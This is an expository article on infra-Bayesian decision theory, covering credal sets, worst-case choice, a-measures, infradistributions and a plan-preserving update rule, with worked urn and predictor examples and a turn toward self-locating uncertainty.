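# Infra-Bayesian decision theory and self-locating uncertainty

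## Why hold a set of probabilities instead of one?

Infra-Bayesianism is a mathematical theory of belief and choice for agents that cannot describe their world in full. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, and Alexander Appel, who writes online as Diffractor, have developed it since 2020. An ordinary Bayesian agent assigns every event a single probability, whereas an infra-Bayesian agent may hold a set of probability distributions without ranking them. It judges each course of action by its expected result under the distribution least favourable to that action, and picks the one that does best. Kosoy and Appel built the theory for reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from the results of their actions. It also bears on the philosophical puzzles of how to choose when somebody has already predicted the choice, and what to expect when one might be any of several copies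 of the same agent.

### An agent with a prior

In each round, the agent takes an action and receives an observation. Its history is the sequence of actions and observations it remembers so far, and its policy is a rule that gives an action for every history. The environment specifies the probability of each possible next observation, given the history and the agent's next action. A policy and an environment together therefore determine the probability of every history the agent might have. Given a utility function that scores histories, each policy has an expected utility in each environment.

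An agent that knew its environment would take the policy with the highest expected utility. A Bayesian agent does not know its environment, so it starts with a list of candidate environments (its hypotheses) and a prior, which gives each a probability. After every observation, it multiplies each hypothesis's weight by the probability that hypothesis gave to the observation, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. Suppose the prior is split evenly between a fair coin and a coin that always lands heads. Observing one head changes their weights to 1/3 and 2/3, while a tail would have permanently reduced the second coin's weight to 0.

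All this works well if the true environment is on the list, an assumption that learning theorists call realizability. Gelb (2025), in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, describes a prior that gives the truth any positive weight, however small, as having a "grain of truth". A theorem of Blackwell and Dubins then ensures that the agent's predictions approach the true probabilities along the policy it follows. (It may stay wrong for ever about what other policies would have brought.)

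Without realizability, how well a Bayesian agent predicts depends on luck. Gelb considers an agent that believes it is watching a coin of unknown bias, with all biases equally likely. After h heads in n flips, it gives the next head a probability of (h + 1)/(n + 2). If the flips strictly alternate between heads and tails, the estimate settles at 1/2, which misses the pattern but is the best its hypotheses allow. If the flips instead come in runs that double in length (1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on), the error never dies out. After seven flips the agent has seen five heads and gives heads a probability of 6/9, just as eight tails begin. By the end of those eight it favours tails, but the next sixteen flips are heads.

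### Why the truth is not on the list

An agent has to compute with all its hypotheses, so each must be simpler than the agent, but the world is not. Diffractor and Kosoy pointed out in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (August 2020) that the environment of a general AI system is the entire world, which contains the system itself and may contain other agents more complex than it. In an interview on AXRP, Daniel Filan's podcast on AI safety research, Kosoy objected that "Bayesian agents have a dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity."

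Suppose that Omega, a predictor often used in decision theory problems, can perfectly simulate an agent called Bob. If Bob could simulate Omega just as well, his simulation would contain a perfect model of himself. He could look up what he was about to do and do the opposite, which would make the model wrong. So at least one of them must lack a full model of the other.

A reader replied to Gelb that a learner can sometimes identify a hypothesis it could never run. For example, one rule might label each network with the size of its largest group of nodes that are all linked to each other, and another with the size of its largest group with no links between them. Both are very hard to compute in general, but a single query can tell them apart, because on a network of n nodes with every possible link, the first rule gives n and the second gives 1. The answer in the same discussion was that such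 cases are contrived, and that nobody could write down a class of hypotheses that is both feasible to learn and contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right in practice, though it is not a theorem.

### The even and the odd bits

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*, Kosoy argues that an incomplete list of hypotheses can keep a Bayesian agent from learning even the patterns it has a hypothesis for. Her example is an endless sequence of bits. The even-numbered bits follow a rule that one of the agent's hypotheses gets right, but the odd-numbered bits match nothing in the prior. She argues that the agent then fails to converge even on the even-numbered bits.

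An example with made-up numbers (not Kosoy's) shows how. Under hypothesis A, every even bit is 0 and each odd bit has a 10% chance of being 1. Under hypothesis B, every bit is a fair coin flip. In fact every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. Each observed pair of bits has probability 1 × 0.1 = 0.1 under A and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 under B, so the odds move towards B by a factor of 2.5 per pair, and by more than 9,000 after ten pairs. The agent ends up nearly certain that the even bits are coin flips, although every even bit it has seen was 0. The same happens in the long run whenever more than about 58% of the odd bits are 1. This is because Bayes's rule weights a hypothesis by all its predictions together, so A's poor predictions of the odd bits outweigh its perfect predictions of the even ones.

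The odd bits cause this problem only because A and B assign them different probabilities. If both hypotheses assigned them the same probabilities, those factors would cancel and the odds of A would double with every pair. So the argument shows only that the Bayesian *may* fail, which is weaker than what Kosoy says in the interview.

A much richer prior can also solve the agent's problem. Solomonoff induction is an idealised predictor that mixes all computable hypotheses, giving more weight to those with shorter programs. Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane (2011), in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits*, studied it on sequences where each bit in an even position copies the bit before it and the bits in odd positions are arbitrary. In its usual form, where the probabilities of the next bit can sum to less than 1, the predictor can fail to become confident of the copies. If those probabilities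 are rescaled to sum to 1, it learns this pattern and every other computable pattern on selected bits. Their proof relied on an unpublished result. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, could find no public version of that result and proved error bounds in a different way. The sum of the squared errors on the patterned bits is finite, but their bound on it grows exponentially with the length of the program for the pattern. For some patterns, the sum of the unsquared errors grows slowly without limit.

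Kusum (2026) goes further in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, using a reflective oracle. This is a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself, and randomises where a definite answer would contradict itself. Kusum proves that, with this oracle, a single predictor learns to stay within any computable upper and lower limits on the probability of the next bit, whatever the true distribution within those limits. The expected sum of its squared violations is at most a constant plus a multiple of the length of the shortest description of the limits.

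Sets of probabilities are therefore not the only way to learn a partial pattern. But these single predictors are idealisations that no computer could run exactly, and the theorems cover only prediction, not choosing actions. An agent with a short list of hypotheses it can compute with still faces the problem with A and B.

### Leaving the odd bits open

Kosoy's remedy is to let a hypothesis be silent about part of the world. This takes three definitions.

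Knightian uncertainty, named after the economist Frank Knight, is uncertainty to which the agent assigns no single probability. If an urn holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportion, the chance of drawing red could be anything from 0 to 1, and the agent does not settle on 1/2. A credal set is a closed convex set of probability distributions that represents one belief. Kosoy's simplest example on AXRP is an interval, such as every probability of heads from 0.3 to 0.45. "Convex" means that any mixture of two members is also a member, and "closed" means that the set includes its limits, here 0.3 and 0.45. The worst-case rule, or maximin, selects the policy whose lowest expected utility over the set is highest. With that interval, the lowest expected utility is 0.3 for a ticket that pays 1 on heads and 0.55 for one that pays 1 on tails, so the agent takes the tails ticket.

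In symbols, if C is the credal set and U the utility, the agent picks the policy π that maximises

min over μ in C of E[U | μ, π].

Diffractor and Kosoy use the name Murphy for the imagined adversary who picks the worst μ. The environment need not be hostile. If the true distribution is more favorable than Murphy's choice, the agent does better than its guarantee. Whether it makes sense to plan against Murphy is a fair question, but answering it requires the learning theory first.

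For the bits, let C contain every distribution on which all even bits are 0 with certainty. The odd bits are unrestricted, so they may be random, patterned, or uncomputable. Suppose the agent earns 1 for each correct guess of an even bit. Guessing 0 every time earns the full amount under every member of C, including the worst case. If the agent can also guess an odd bit, for 1 if right and −1 if wrong, it declines, because the guess is wrong under some member of C. In general, it follows from the definition that if the true distribution is in C, the policy's expected utility is at least its minimum over C. The agent does not have to know which member of C is the true distribution, or be able to compute it.

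An infra-Bayesian agent has many hypotheses, each of them a set of probability distributions, and a prior over these sets, and it has to learn which set is the right one. *Forecasting using incomplete models* (Kosoy, 2017) had already shown that this kind of learning is possible for pure prediction. The paper treats forecasts as prices in a betting market. Each convex set, called an incomplete model, comes with gamblers whose bets make money if the true distribution lies in that set and the prices don't fit it. The forecaster chooses prices at which the gamblers as a whole make no profit. For any countable family of incomplete models (under mild technical conditions), the forecasts converge with probability 1 to every true model in the family, even if an adversary chooses the unconstrained bits after seeing the forecasts.

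Filan asked Kosoy why an agent shouldn't average over the set and go on as a Bayesian. One of her answers is technical: it is unclear what such an average would mean in an infinite-dimensional space. The more important one is that any average is a single distribution, so using it requires the realizability assumption again. Suppose the average treats the odd bits as fair coin flips, but only a third of them are 1. The true distribution is still in C, so the worst-case guarantee holds. But the actual long-run frequencies have probability zero under the average, so the theorem of Blackwell and Dubins no longer applies.

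In the made-up example, averaging does keep A ahead of B, because A now scores 0.5 per pair and B scores 0.25. But A can still lose to a rival that gives each even bit an 80% chance of being 0 and each odd bit a 90% chance of being 1. If the odd bits are all 1, that rival scores 0.72 per pair and comes to dominate the agent's predictions, so the agent keeps giving each even bit a 20% chance of being 1 forever.

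In an example from Gelb, Omega has two yes-or-no questions, whose answers are independent and equally likely to be yes or no, and chooses which one to ask. The other player may bet on yes, bet on no, or decline. A correct bet gains $1.10 and a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian who assumes that his bet has no influence on the answer, expects to gain 5 cents per bet and plays. But Omega can predict both the answers and Bob's bets, and asks a question that Bob will get wrong whenever there is one. Bob therefore wins only when he would be right on both questions, which happens a quarter of the time, so his actual expected result is 1.10/4 − 3/4, a loss of 47.5 cents. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian, has a credal set that fixes the probabilities of the answers and leaves open how Omega selects the question. Every way of betting has a negative worst-case expected value over that set, so she declines,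 which is worth 0. Bob could also avoid the loss by allowing in his prior that his bet influences the answer, which Gelb considers an odd thing to believe about the world. The example is a problem for Bayesians with ordinary views about causes, but perhaps not for every Bayesian.

### Where the theory comes from

Most of these ideas predate Kosoy and Appel. The philosopher Isaac Levi was representing belief by convex sets of probabilities in the 1970s. In 1989, the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person chooses by the worst case over a set of priors, a rule they named maxmin expected utility. Peter Walley's 1991 book turned imprecise probability into a systematic statistical theory. Kosoy says on AXRP that she had only vaguely heard of imprecise probability when the idea came to her. She also credits Gilboa and Schmeidler with an update rule equivalent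 to her own, in a different mathematical form. The parts she claims as new are the connection to reinforcement learning and the treatment of predictors.

The 2020 posts grew out of Kosoy's earlier work on incomplete models. According to Diffractor and Kosoy, she originated almost all of the ideas and theorems, while Appel wrote everything up and fleshed out the proofs. They found that credal sets alone do not allow a good update rule, so they moved to a more general object, a set of a-measures, each of which is a measure with a constant attached. Wheeler (2021) reports in *Moving Beyond Sets of Probabilities* that specialists in imprecise probability have also changed their foundations, making inference simpler by no longer treating sets of probabilities as fundamental. The founders of infra-Bayesianism now call the notation of their first posts obsolete and send newcomers to Gelb's *Fundamentals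 of Infra-Bayesianism*.

### Not knowing which one you are

Self-locating uncertainty is uncertainty about who, where or when one is in a world, which can remain even when the world is fully described. For example, if an operator copies a program onto two machines and feeds both the same inputs, each copy could have a full description of both machines and still be unable to tell which one it is running on. Sleeping Beauty, the best-known philosophical case, involves only one person, who wakes more than once and does not remember the earlier awakenings. The event notice *Infra-Bayesianism with Vanessa Kosoy* quotes a description by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has supported Kosoy's work. The description lists anthropics, the study of self-locating uncertainty, among the problems to which infra-Bayesianism seems applicable.

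The agent model above assumed one agent with one history, so "the next observation" referred to a single observation. If an agent can be copied, there are several next observations, each seen by some copy. All the copies run the same policy, and its actions may determine how many copies there will be. The probability of the next observation then depends on which copy's observation is meant, and even a complete description of the physics may not specify that.

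## What is an infra-Bayesian belief?

Even an agent with no copies needs a richer kind of belief than a credal set. When the agent plans for the worst case, it considers every branch of the future. If it later ignores the branches that did not occur, it can prefer a different action from the one it planned.

### A measure and a constant

Suppose a machine either stops at once and pays the agent 1, or releases a ball that is red or black. The agent considers two distributions possible. P gives stopping a probability of 0.5, red 0.25 and black 0.25, while Q gives them 0.6, 0 and 0.4 respectively. If the machine releases a ball, the agent must choose, before seeing its colour, between a ticket that pays 1 if the ball is red and a sure payment of 0.1.

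When planning, the agent expects 0.75 from the ticket under P and 0.6 under Q. It expects 0.55 from the sure payment under P and 0.64 under Q. The ticket's worst case is 0.6 and the sure payment's is 0.55, so the agent plans to take the ticket. Then a ball comes out. If the agent conditions P and Q separately, red has probability 0.5 under P and 0 under Q. The ticket is now worth 0 in the worst case, so the agent takes the sure payment of 0.1 and breaks its plan.

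An a-measure stores what the agent needs to avoid this. It is a pair (m, b), where m is a measure and b is a constant of at least 0. The measure gives each outcome a weight of at least 0, and the weights need not sum to 1. A payoff function f assigns each outcome a number from 0 to 1, and the a-measure values it at

m(f) + b, where m(f) is the sum of m(x)·f(x) over all outcomes x.

With infinitely many outcomes, the sum becomes an integral and f has to be continuous.

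The constant b is the expected utility from branches the agent is no longer on. Nothing the agent does now can change it. If we write an a-measure as (weight on red, weight on black; b), then when the ball comes out, P becomes (0.25, 0.25; 0.5), where b = 0.5 × 1, and Q similarly becomes (0, 0.4; 0.6). These a-measures give the ticket and the sure payment the same values as in the plan, so the agent still takes the ticket.

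The total weight of m also matters. It is 0.5 for P and 0.4 for Q, the probability each distribution gave to a ball appearing. *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* (adamShimi, 2021) explains that updating each distribution separately and rescaling it to 1 would discard this information.

### Which sets of a-measures count as beliefs

A belief is a set of a-measures (m, b), and its expectation E(f) is the lowest value of m(f) + b over the set. With n possible outcomes, each a-measure is a point with n + 1 coordinates, and E(f) is the smallest dot product between a point in the set and the list of payoffs followed by a 1.

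Different sets can give the same E(f) for every f, and an agent that follows the worst-case rule would act the same way with any of them. Diffractor and Kosoy made such sets count as one belief by adding to each set every point that doesn't change E. The result is an infradistribution, a non-empty set that is closed, convex, upper-complete and normalised, and that meets two more technical conditions.

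Closure adds the limits of the set. If the values in the set fall toward 0.3 without reaching it, the greatest lower bound is already 0.3, and adding the limit gives the set a member that attains it. Convexity adds all mixtures of the set's members. The value of a mixture is the same mixture of its parts' values, so it can't be lower than the lowest of them.

Upper-completeness adds points that are at least as good as an existing member for every payoff function. For example, (0.15, 0.05; 0.8) is never worth less than (0.25, 0.25; 0.5). Subtracting the second from the first gives (−0.1, −0.2; 0.3), which is worth 0.3 minus 0.1 times the red payoff minus 0.2 times the black payoff. This can't be negative, because payoffs are at most 1. A pair like this, whose negative weights total no more than b in size, is an sa-measure (the s stands for "signed"). A set is upper-complete if adding any sa-measure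 to a member always gives another member. Diffractor and Kosoy proved that making a closed convex set upper-complete adds exactly the points that don't lower its worst-case value for any payoff function. Two such sets with the same worst-case value for every payoff function therefore become the same infradistribution.

The negative weights are only a bookkeeping device. E(f) depends only on the minimal points, the members that can't be reached from another member by adding a non-zero sa-measure. An infradistribution can't have negative weights at its minimal points. Unlike closure and convexity, this condition excludes some beliefs, those where raising a payoff could lower E. The other technical condition is that E must be uniformly continuous, which adamShimi treats as a mathematical convenience with little philosophical content.

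Normalisation requires E(0) = 0 and E(1) = 1, where 0 and 1 stand for the constant payoff functions. In the machine example, E(0) is 0.5 and E(1) is 1. To normalise, the agent subtracts E(0) from every b and then divides everything by E(1) − E(0), here 0.5. That gives (0.5, 0.5; 0) and (0, 0.8; 0.2). The ticket is now worth 0.2 and the sure payment 0.1. Normalisation changes the values but keeps their order, so the worst-case rule makes the same choices as before. It fails only if E(0) = E(1), which means that Murphy can hold the agent to the same utility whatever the payoffs are. The Bayesian counterpart is conditioning on an event of probability zero.

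### The same belief as a function

Instead of listing a-measures, one can describe a belief by the number E(f) it gives to each payoff function. For the normalised machine example, with payoffs r on red and s on black, this function is

h(r, s) = min(0.5r + 0.5s, 0.8s + 0.2).

| Payoff on red, black | Value under (0.5, 0.5; 0) | Value under (0, 0.8; 0.2) | E(f) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
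| 1, 0 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0, 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

One can find E(f) from the set by comparing the two a-measures, as in the table, or from the function h by checking which formula applies. If r is less than 0.6s + 0.4, h is 0.5r + 0.5s. If r is greater, h is 0.8s + 0.2. The formulas agree when r = 0.6s + 0.4. The red ticket has r = 1 and s = 0, so the second formula applies and gives 0.2, as in the table. One can also recover the a-measures from h, because in each region its slopes are the weights on red and black and its constant term is b.

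The function is monotone, so raising a payoff never lowers the value. It is also concave, so the average of two payoff functions is worth at least the average of their values. In the example, half a red ticket and half a black ticket together pay 0.5 whatever happens, so their combined value under E is 0.5, while the average of the two tickets' separate values is 0.35. Hedging helps because Murphy has to pick a single a-measure against the combined payoff, and an a-measure that lowers the red ticket's expected payoff raises the black ticket's.

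The duality theorem shows that the two descriptions are equivalent. Every infradistribution gives a function h on payoffs that is monotone, concave and uniformly continuous, with h(0) = 0 and h(1) = 1. Every function with these properties comes from exactly one infradistribution, which consists of all pairs (m, b) with m(f) + b ≥ h(f) for every f. adamShimi describes the case of a single outcome, where h is a hill-shaped curve over the payoffs from 0 to 1. Each pair (m, b) in the infradistribution is then a straight line with slope m and intercept b that lies on or above the curve, and the minimal points are the lines that touch it.

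An ordinary probability distribution also gives a function with all these properties, and this function is linear. Moving from a Bayesian to an infra-Bayesian belief means weakening "linear" to "concave". This is why so many ideas from probability theory have infra-Bayesian versions, which are often easier to define for functions than for sets. The theorem implies that anyone who values payoffs by a rule with these properties is acting as if Murphy picked from some set of a-measures. It is not an argument for the worst-case rule, because the definition of E already takes the lowest value.

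### Crisp beliefs and the newer notation

An infradistribution is crisp if its minimal points are all probability distributions with b = 0. Crisp infradistributions are the credal sets in this more general setting, and their E(f) is the lowest expected payoff over the distributions in the set. Halving every payoff therefore halves the value. With the earlier interval for heads, from 0.3 to 0.45, cutting the heads ticket's payout from 1 to 0.5 lowers its value from 0.3 to 0.15. The machine belief is not crisp. Under it, a red ticket is worth 0.2 whether it pays 1 or 0.5, because in both cases the worst a-measure puts no weight on red and has b = 0.2.

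Most of *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism*, Gelb's introduction to the theory, uses only credal sets. The last part, *Formalizing Newcombian Problems with Fuzzy Infra-Bayesianism* (2025), covers the general case in terms of loss. The agent has a loss function L with values from 0 to 1 and tries to minimize its maximum expected loss. Setting L = 1 − f converts between this convention and the one that uses f.

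The newer notation uses contributions instead of a-measures, so it doesn't need b. A contribution gives each outcome a weight of at least 0, with a total of at most 1. Any missing weight causes no loss, which is the same as a payoff of 1. A contribution with total weight w therefore corresponds to an a-measure with b = 1 − w. A supracontribution is a closed convex set of contributions that includes the all-zero one and is downward closed, meaning that lowering the weights of a member always gives another member. Including these lower-weight members doesn't change the highest expected loss, because lowering weights can't raise expected loss.

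In this notation, the machine belief comes from the contributions (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.8). A red ticket has a loss of 0 on red and 1 on black, so its expected loss is 0.5 under the first contribution and 0.8 under the second. The higher loss is 0.8, which matches the earlier value of 0.2 because 1 − 0.8 = 0.2. Some texts, including those on the physicalist version of the theory, use the prefix "ultra-" for these mirrored objects. An ultradistribution is a set of this kind that contains at least one full probability distribution. This requirement is the counterpart of E(0) = 0.

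The definitions imply that the newer notation covers slightly less. An a-measure with a total weight of 2 and b = 0 can be a minimal point of an infradistribution, but it is not a contribution. Gelb interprets a contribution's missing weight as the probability of a logical contradiction, which is useful for modelling perfect predictors.

Gelb also describes supracontributions as fuzzy sets of distributions. A distribution's degree of membership is the largest factor, up to 1, by which one can multiply it and stay inside the set. In the machine belief, "certainly black" has degree 0.8 and the even distribution has degree 1. This description is slightly imprecise, because even a crisp belief has partial members. For example, "certainly heads" has degree 0.5 in the crisp belief whose credal set contains only a fair coin.

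### From beliefs to laws

In the machine example, the agent had no influence on the ball. For a reinforcement learner, the outcomes are whole histories, which depend on what it does, so its hypotheses are laws. A law Λ assigns to each policy π a belief Λ(π) about the resulting histories. The agent picks the policy π whose belief Λ(π) gives its utility function the highest expected value. The 2020 posts call laws "belief functions".

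The simplest laws come from sets of environments. One runs π in every environment in the set, collects the resulting distributions over histories, and adds all mixtures and limits. Different sets can generate the same law, so using the set itself as the hypothesis would be redundant. Diffractor and Kosoy give an example with two actions and two outcomes, both numbered 0 and 1. One environment always returns outcome 0 and another always returns outcome 1. Adding a third, which returns the number of the action, doesn't change the law. If the agent's policy is to take action 0, the third environment produces the same history as the first, and if the policy is to take action 1, it produces the same history as the second.

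This relies on the agent having a definite action for every history. If it could toss a private coin, it would notice that the third environment always matched its action. Diffractor and Kosoy use only deterministic policies, because a private coin requires a source of randomness that the rest of the world can neither read nor disturb. An agent can still randomise with a random number generator, but the generator is part of the environment and may be biased.

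The beliefs a law assigns to policies must vary continuously with the policy, and beliefs about shorter and longer histories must be consistent with each other. Some laws describe worlds with predictors, where what happens depends on what the agent would have done in other situations. Because of this dependence, these laws do not come from any set of ordinary environments.

### A prior over laws

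An agent with several laws gives each a prior probability w. For any policy, the expectation under the mixture is the weighted sum

E(f) = w₁E₁(f) + w₂E₂(f) + …

where each term uses the belief that one law assigns to that policy. In terms of sets, one picks an a-measure from each law's belief and averages them with the prior's weights, and the mixed belief contains every average obtainable this way. Murphy is free to choose within each law but can't change the weights.

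Suppose one law puts the probability of heads between 0.3 and 0.45, another allows any probability from 0 to 1, and each law has a prior probability of 1/2. The mixture is the interval from 0.15 to 0.725. A ticket that pays 1 on heads is worth 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.15. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about which law holds would have the interval from 0 to 1 and would value the ticket at 0. The second law still makes an agent with the 1/2 prior more cautious. That agent would give up the ticket for a sure payment of 0.2, although the ticket is worth 0.3 under the first law alone.

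The agent can assign precise probabilities to the laws, even though it avoids them within each law, because the list only has to include a correct partial description of the world, not the true environment. One could start from a prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to compute with, and replace each with a simpler law that leaves the hard parts open. The weights then mainly determine how much the agent cares about doing well under each law, with less weight on complicated laws that take longer to learn.

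## How does the agent update and still keep to its plan?

In the machine example, the agent kept to its plan because the constant b recorded what it would have earned if the machine had stopped. The general update rule does the same for any observation, recording what the agent would have earned if it had observed something else. Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 urn example shows why the agent needs such a rule and how much the result depends on payoffs it can no longer get.

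### A plan that breaks

The urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportion. Someone draws a ball. If it is yellow, the agent receives 1 whatever it does. Otherwise, the agent is told that the ball is not yellow and bets on red or black, receiving 1 if it is right. The agent knows all this in advance. Its credal set contains every distribution that gives red probability 1/3, black p and yellow 2/3 − p, with p anywhere from 0 to 2/3.

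A plan to bet on black pays if the ball is black or yellow. There are 60 such balls, so the plan is worth 2/3 under every member of the set. A plan to bet on red is worth 1 − p, which falls to 1/3 if there are no yellow balls, so the agent plans to bet on black.

Then it hears "not yellow". Suppose it conditions each distribution separately, which economists call full Bayesian updating. The probability of red is now (1/3)/(1/3 + p), which lies between 1/3 and 1, and the probability of black lies between 0 and 2/3. In the worst case, a bet on red is worth 1/3 and a bet on black is worth 0, so the agent bets on red.

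The worst case for black changed. An urn with no black balls did not hurt the original plan, because its 60 yellow balls paid 1 each. Separate conditioning keeps the possibility that there are no black balls but drops the payment from yellow balls that made up for it.

A less ignorant agent can also abandon its plan. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) gives an example with an urn of 120 balls, in which 40 are black and the probability of red lies between 1/4 and 5/12. If yellow pays 1, planning to bet on red guarantees an expected payoff of 2/3, while planning to bet on black guarantees only 7/12. After the agent learns "not yellow", conditioning each prior separately gives black a probability of at least 4/9 and red at least 3/7, so the agent switches to black.

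An agent is dynamically consistent if it still wants to follow its plan after making an observation it planned for. Without this property, information can have a negative value. In the 90-ball urn, a bet on black made without hearing whether the ball is yellow guarantees 2/3, but after hearing, the agent would switch to red, which guarantees only 1/3. An agent that foresaw this switch would pay up to 1/3 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow.

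### The update rule

Let L be the event the agent observes and g the payoff it would have received outside L. For any payoff f on L, write f∗g for the function that equals f on L and g elsewhere. An a-measure (m, b) values this function at

m(f∗g) + b = m_L(f) + m_rest(g) + b,

where m_L is the part of m on L and m_rest is the part outside it. At L, the agent can still influence f, but the last two terms are fixed. The update therefore replaces (m, b) with (m_L, b + m_rest(g)). It removes the weight outside L and adds the utility that weight would have brought to the constant.

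After the agent has done this to every a-measure in its set, the lowest value for a payoff f is E(f∗g). Normalising the set, as in the machine example, gives the updated belief

E′(f) = [E(f∗g) − E(0∗g)] / [E(1∗g) − E(0∗g)].

The rule also covers uncertain evidence. In that case, L gives the probability of the observation given each outcome, and f∗g is L·f + (1 − L)·g. If a witness says "not yellow" for every red or black ball and for one yellow ball in ten, L is 1 on red and black and 0.1 on yellow.

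For an agent that acts over time, L is its history so far. The payoff g is the utility the agent would have had by following its policy in the histories that branched off earlier. To update, the agent therefore needs its utility function and its policy, whereas a Bayesian needs only the probabilities.

### The urn under three payoffs for yellow

This example applies the rule to the 90-ball urn (the numbers are not from Diffractor and Kosoy). After the agent learns "not yellow", each distribution becomes an a-measure with weight 1/3 on red, weight p on black and constant (2/3 − p)g. Since there may be no yellow balls, E(0∗g) is 0 for every g, so the update only divides the value of each plan by E(1∗g). Each cell in the last three columns shows the value in the plan, then the updated value.

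| Yellow pays (g) | E(1∗g) | Bet on red | Bet on black | Half a bet on black |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/3, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 | 1/3, 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3 | 1/3, 1/3 |

The agent keeps its plan whether g is 1 or 0, and in both cases its updated belief is a single probability distribution. With g = 1, yellow pays 1, so Murphy makes the number of yellow balls as small as possible. The agent then acts as if there were 30 red and 60 black balls, so black is still worth twice as much as red. With g = 0, yellow pays nothing, so Murphy makes the number of black balls as small as possible. The agent then acts as if the ball were certainly red, so it still bets on red, as it had planned.

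With g = 1/2, bets on red and black are worth the same, and half a bet on black is worth as much as a whole one. In general, a bet that pays s on black is worth s up to s = 1/2, and 1/2 for any larger s. When s is below 1/2, the worst case is an urn with no yellow balls. Once the bet pays more than yellow would have, the worst case is an urn with no black balls, where a larger stake adds nothing.

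No credal set can represent this belief, because under a credal set half a bet on black would be worth half as much as a whole one. The two a-measures that represent the belief, written as (red, black; b), are (1/2, 1; 0) and (1/2, 0; 1/2). The first has a total weight of 3/2, which is more than the newer notation allows.

### Why the plan stands

In the formula for E′(f), only E(f∗g) depends on f. The rest is a fixed subtraction and a division by a positive number, so E′ ranks payoffs the same way E ranks them with g filled in outside L. If g is what the plan earns outside L, E is ranking whole plans that differ only on L, and the agent keeps that ranking after reaching L. If the denominator is 0, the rule gives no updated belief, but then every option on L was worth the same in the plan, so no choice there can make the plan worse.

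For a single distribution μ, the update rule reduces to Bayes's rule. E(f∗g) is the sum of a part from L and a part from outside L. The outside part is the same in all four terms of the formula, so it cancels, leaving the expected payoff on L divided by the probability of L. A Bayesian can therefore forget the payoffs it would have received in other branches and still keep to its plan. With several distributions, the lowest value of a sum need not be the sum of the lowest values, so g does not cancel.

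Diffractor and Kosoy also proved that updating on one event and then another gives the same belief as updating on both at once, as long as g stays the same. So an agent can process its history step by step or all together.

The agent updates a prior over laws almost as a Bayesian would. It updates each law's belief, multiplies the law's weight by that law's E(1∗g) − E(0∗g), and rescales the weights to sum to 1. For a single distribution, this factor is the probability of the observation. In general, it measures how much the agent's choices on L could matter under that law. If Murphy can hold the agent to the same utility on L whatever the agent does, the factor is 0 and so is the law's new weight.

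Suppose the agent gives weight 1/2 to the urn of unknown composition and 1/2 to an urn with exactly 30 balls of each colour. If yellow pays 1, the factors for the unknown and known urns are 1 and 2/3, and observing "not yellow" changes the weights to 3/5 and 2/5. If yellow pays 0, the factors are 1/3 and 2/3, and the weights become 1/3 and 2/3. The same observation therefore favours the unknown urn when yellow pays 1 and the known urn when yellow pays 0. The weights reflect both the agent's estimate of which law is true and what it stands to gain or lose.

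### An older rule in a new form

The equivalent rule that Kosoy credited to Gilboa and Schmeidler in her interview with Filan comes from their 1993 paper on updating ambiguous beliefs. Under this rule, an agent that has observed an event ranks two options as it would have ranked them beforehand if both had the same payoffs outside the event. This is the comparison of f∗g with f′∗g, stated for preferences instead of beliefs.

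Hanany and Klibanoff nevertheless list the rules in the 1993 paper among those that reverse plans. Both statements can be true, because a rule of this form keeps the agent to its plan only if it fills in the payoffs that the plan would have brought. One well-known rule in the paper, maximum likelihood updating, keeps only the distributions that gave the observation the highest probability and conditions them on it. In the urn example, this leaves the agent believing that there are 30 red and 60 black balls, the same belief as with g = 1. An agent that used this rule regardless of what yellow paid would bet on black even if yellow paid nothing, although it had planned to bet on red in that case.

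Diffractor and Kosoy state the rule for a-measures and concave functions. In this form, the rule yields an object the agent can update again and mix with other hypotheses, and the proof of consistency takes a few lines.

### Payoffs from branches that did not happen

Once the agent knows that a ball is not yellow, it seems wrong for its belief about the ball to depend on what a yellow ball would have paid. In *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, Pires (2002) turned this intuition into the axiom that preferences after an event do not depend on what the options would have paid if the event had not happened. Together with Gilboa and Schmeidler's worst-case axioms and some conditions linking preferences before and after the event, this axiom implies that the agent updates by conditioning every distribution separately.

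Hanany and Klibanoff compare the 90-ball urn where yellow pays 0 with the one where yellow pays 1. The best plan is to bet on red in the first case and black in the second. After "not yellow", the agent faces the same ball, bets and payoffs in both cases, so a rule that ignores what yellow would have paid must recommend the same bet in both, which breaks one of the plans. Under any update rule, then, anyone who accepts both plans has to give up either the axiom or consistency.

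Infra-Bayesianism gives up the axiom. The defence is updateless, meaning that a choice is judged as part of a whole policy, from the agent's point of view before it observed anything. Over many draws, an agent that always bets on black is paid on about two thirds of them, however the 60 balls divide into black and yellow. An agent that always bets on red is paid on every draw if there are no black balls, but on only a third if there are no yellow ones. An agent that hears "not yellow" may worry that there are no black balls, in which case a bet on black would lose. But it would hear "not yellow" on only a third of the draws from such an urn, and it would be paid on the rest, which are all yellow.

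A reader of Diffractor and Kosoy's introduction asked why a past self's view should count for more than a present self's. Kosoy answered that one can ask the same of Bayes's rule, since nothing forces a person's present beliefs to be related to their past ones by that rule. More specifically, she argued that the guarantees of learning theory are stated from the point of view of the prior, so an algorithm designed to meet them should stay consistent with the prior. She allowed for exceptions where the earlier self has grounds to trust the later self's reasoning more than its own, for example because the later self has run more computations.

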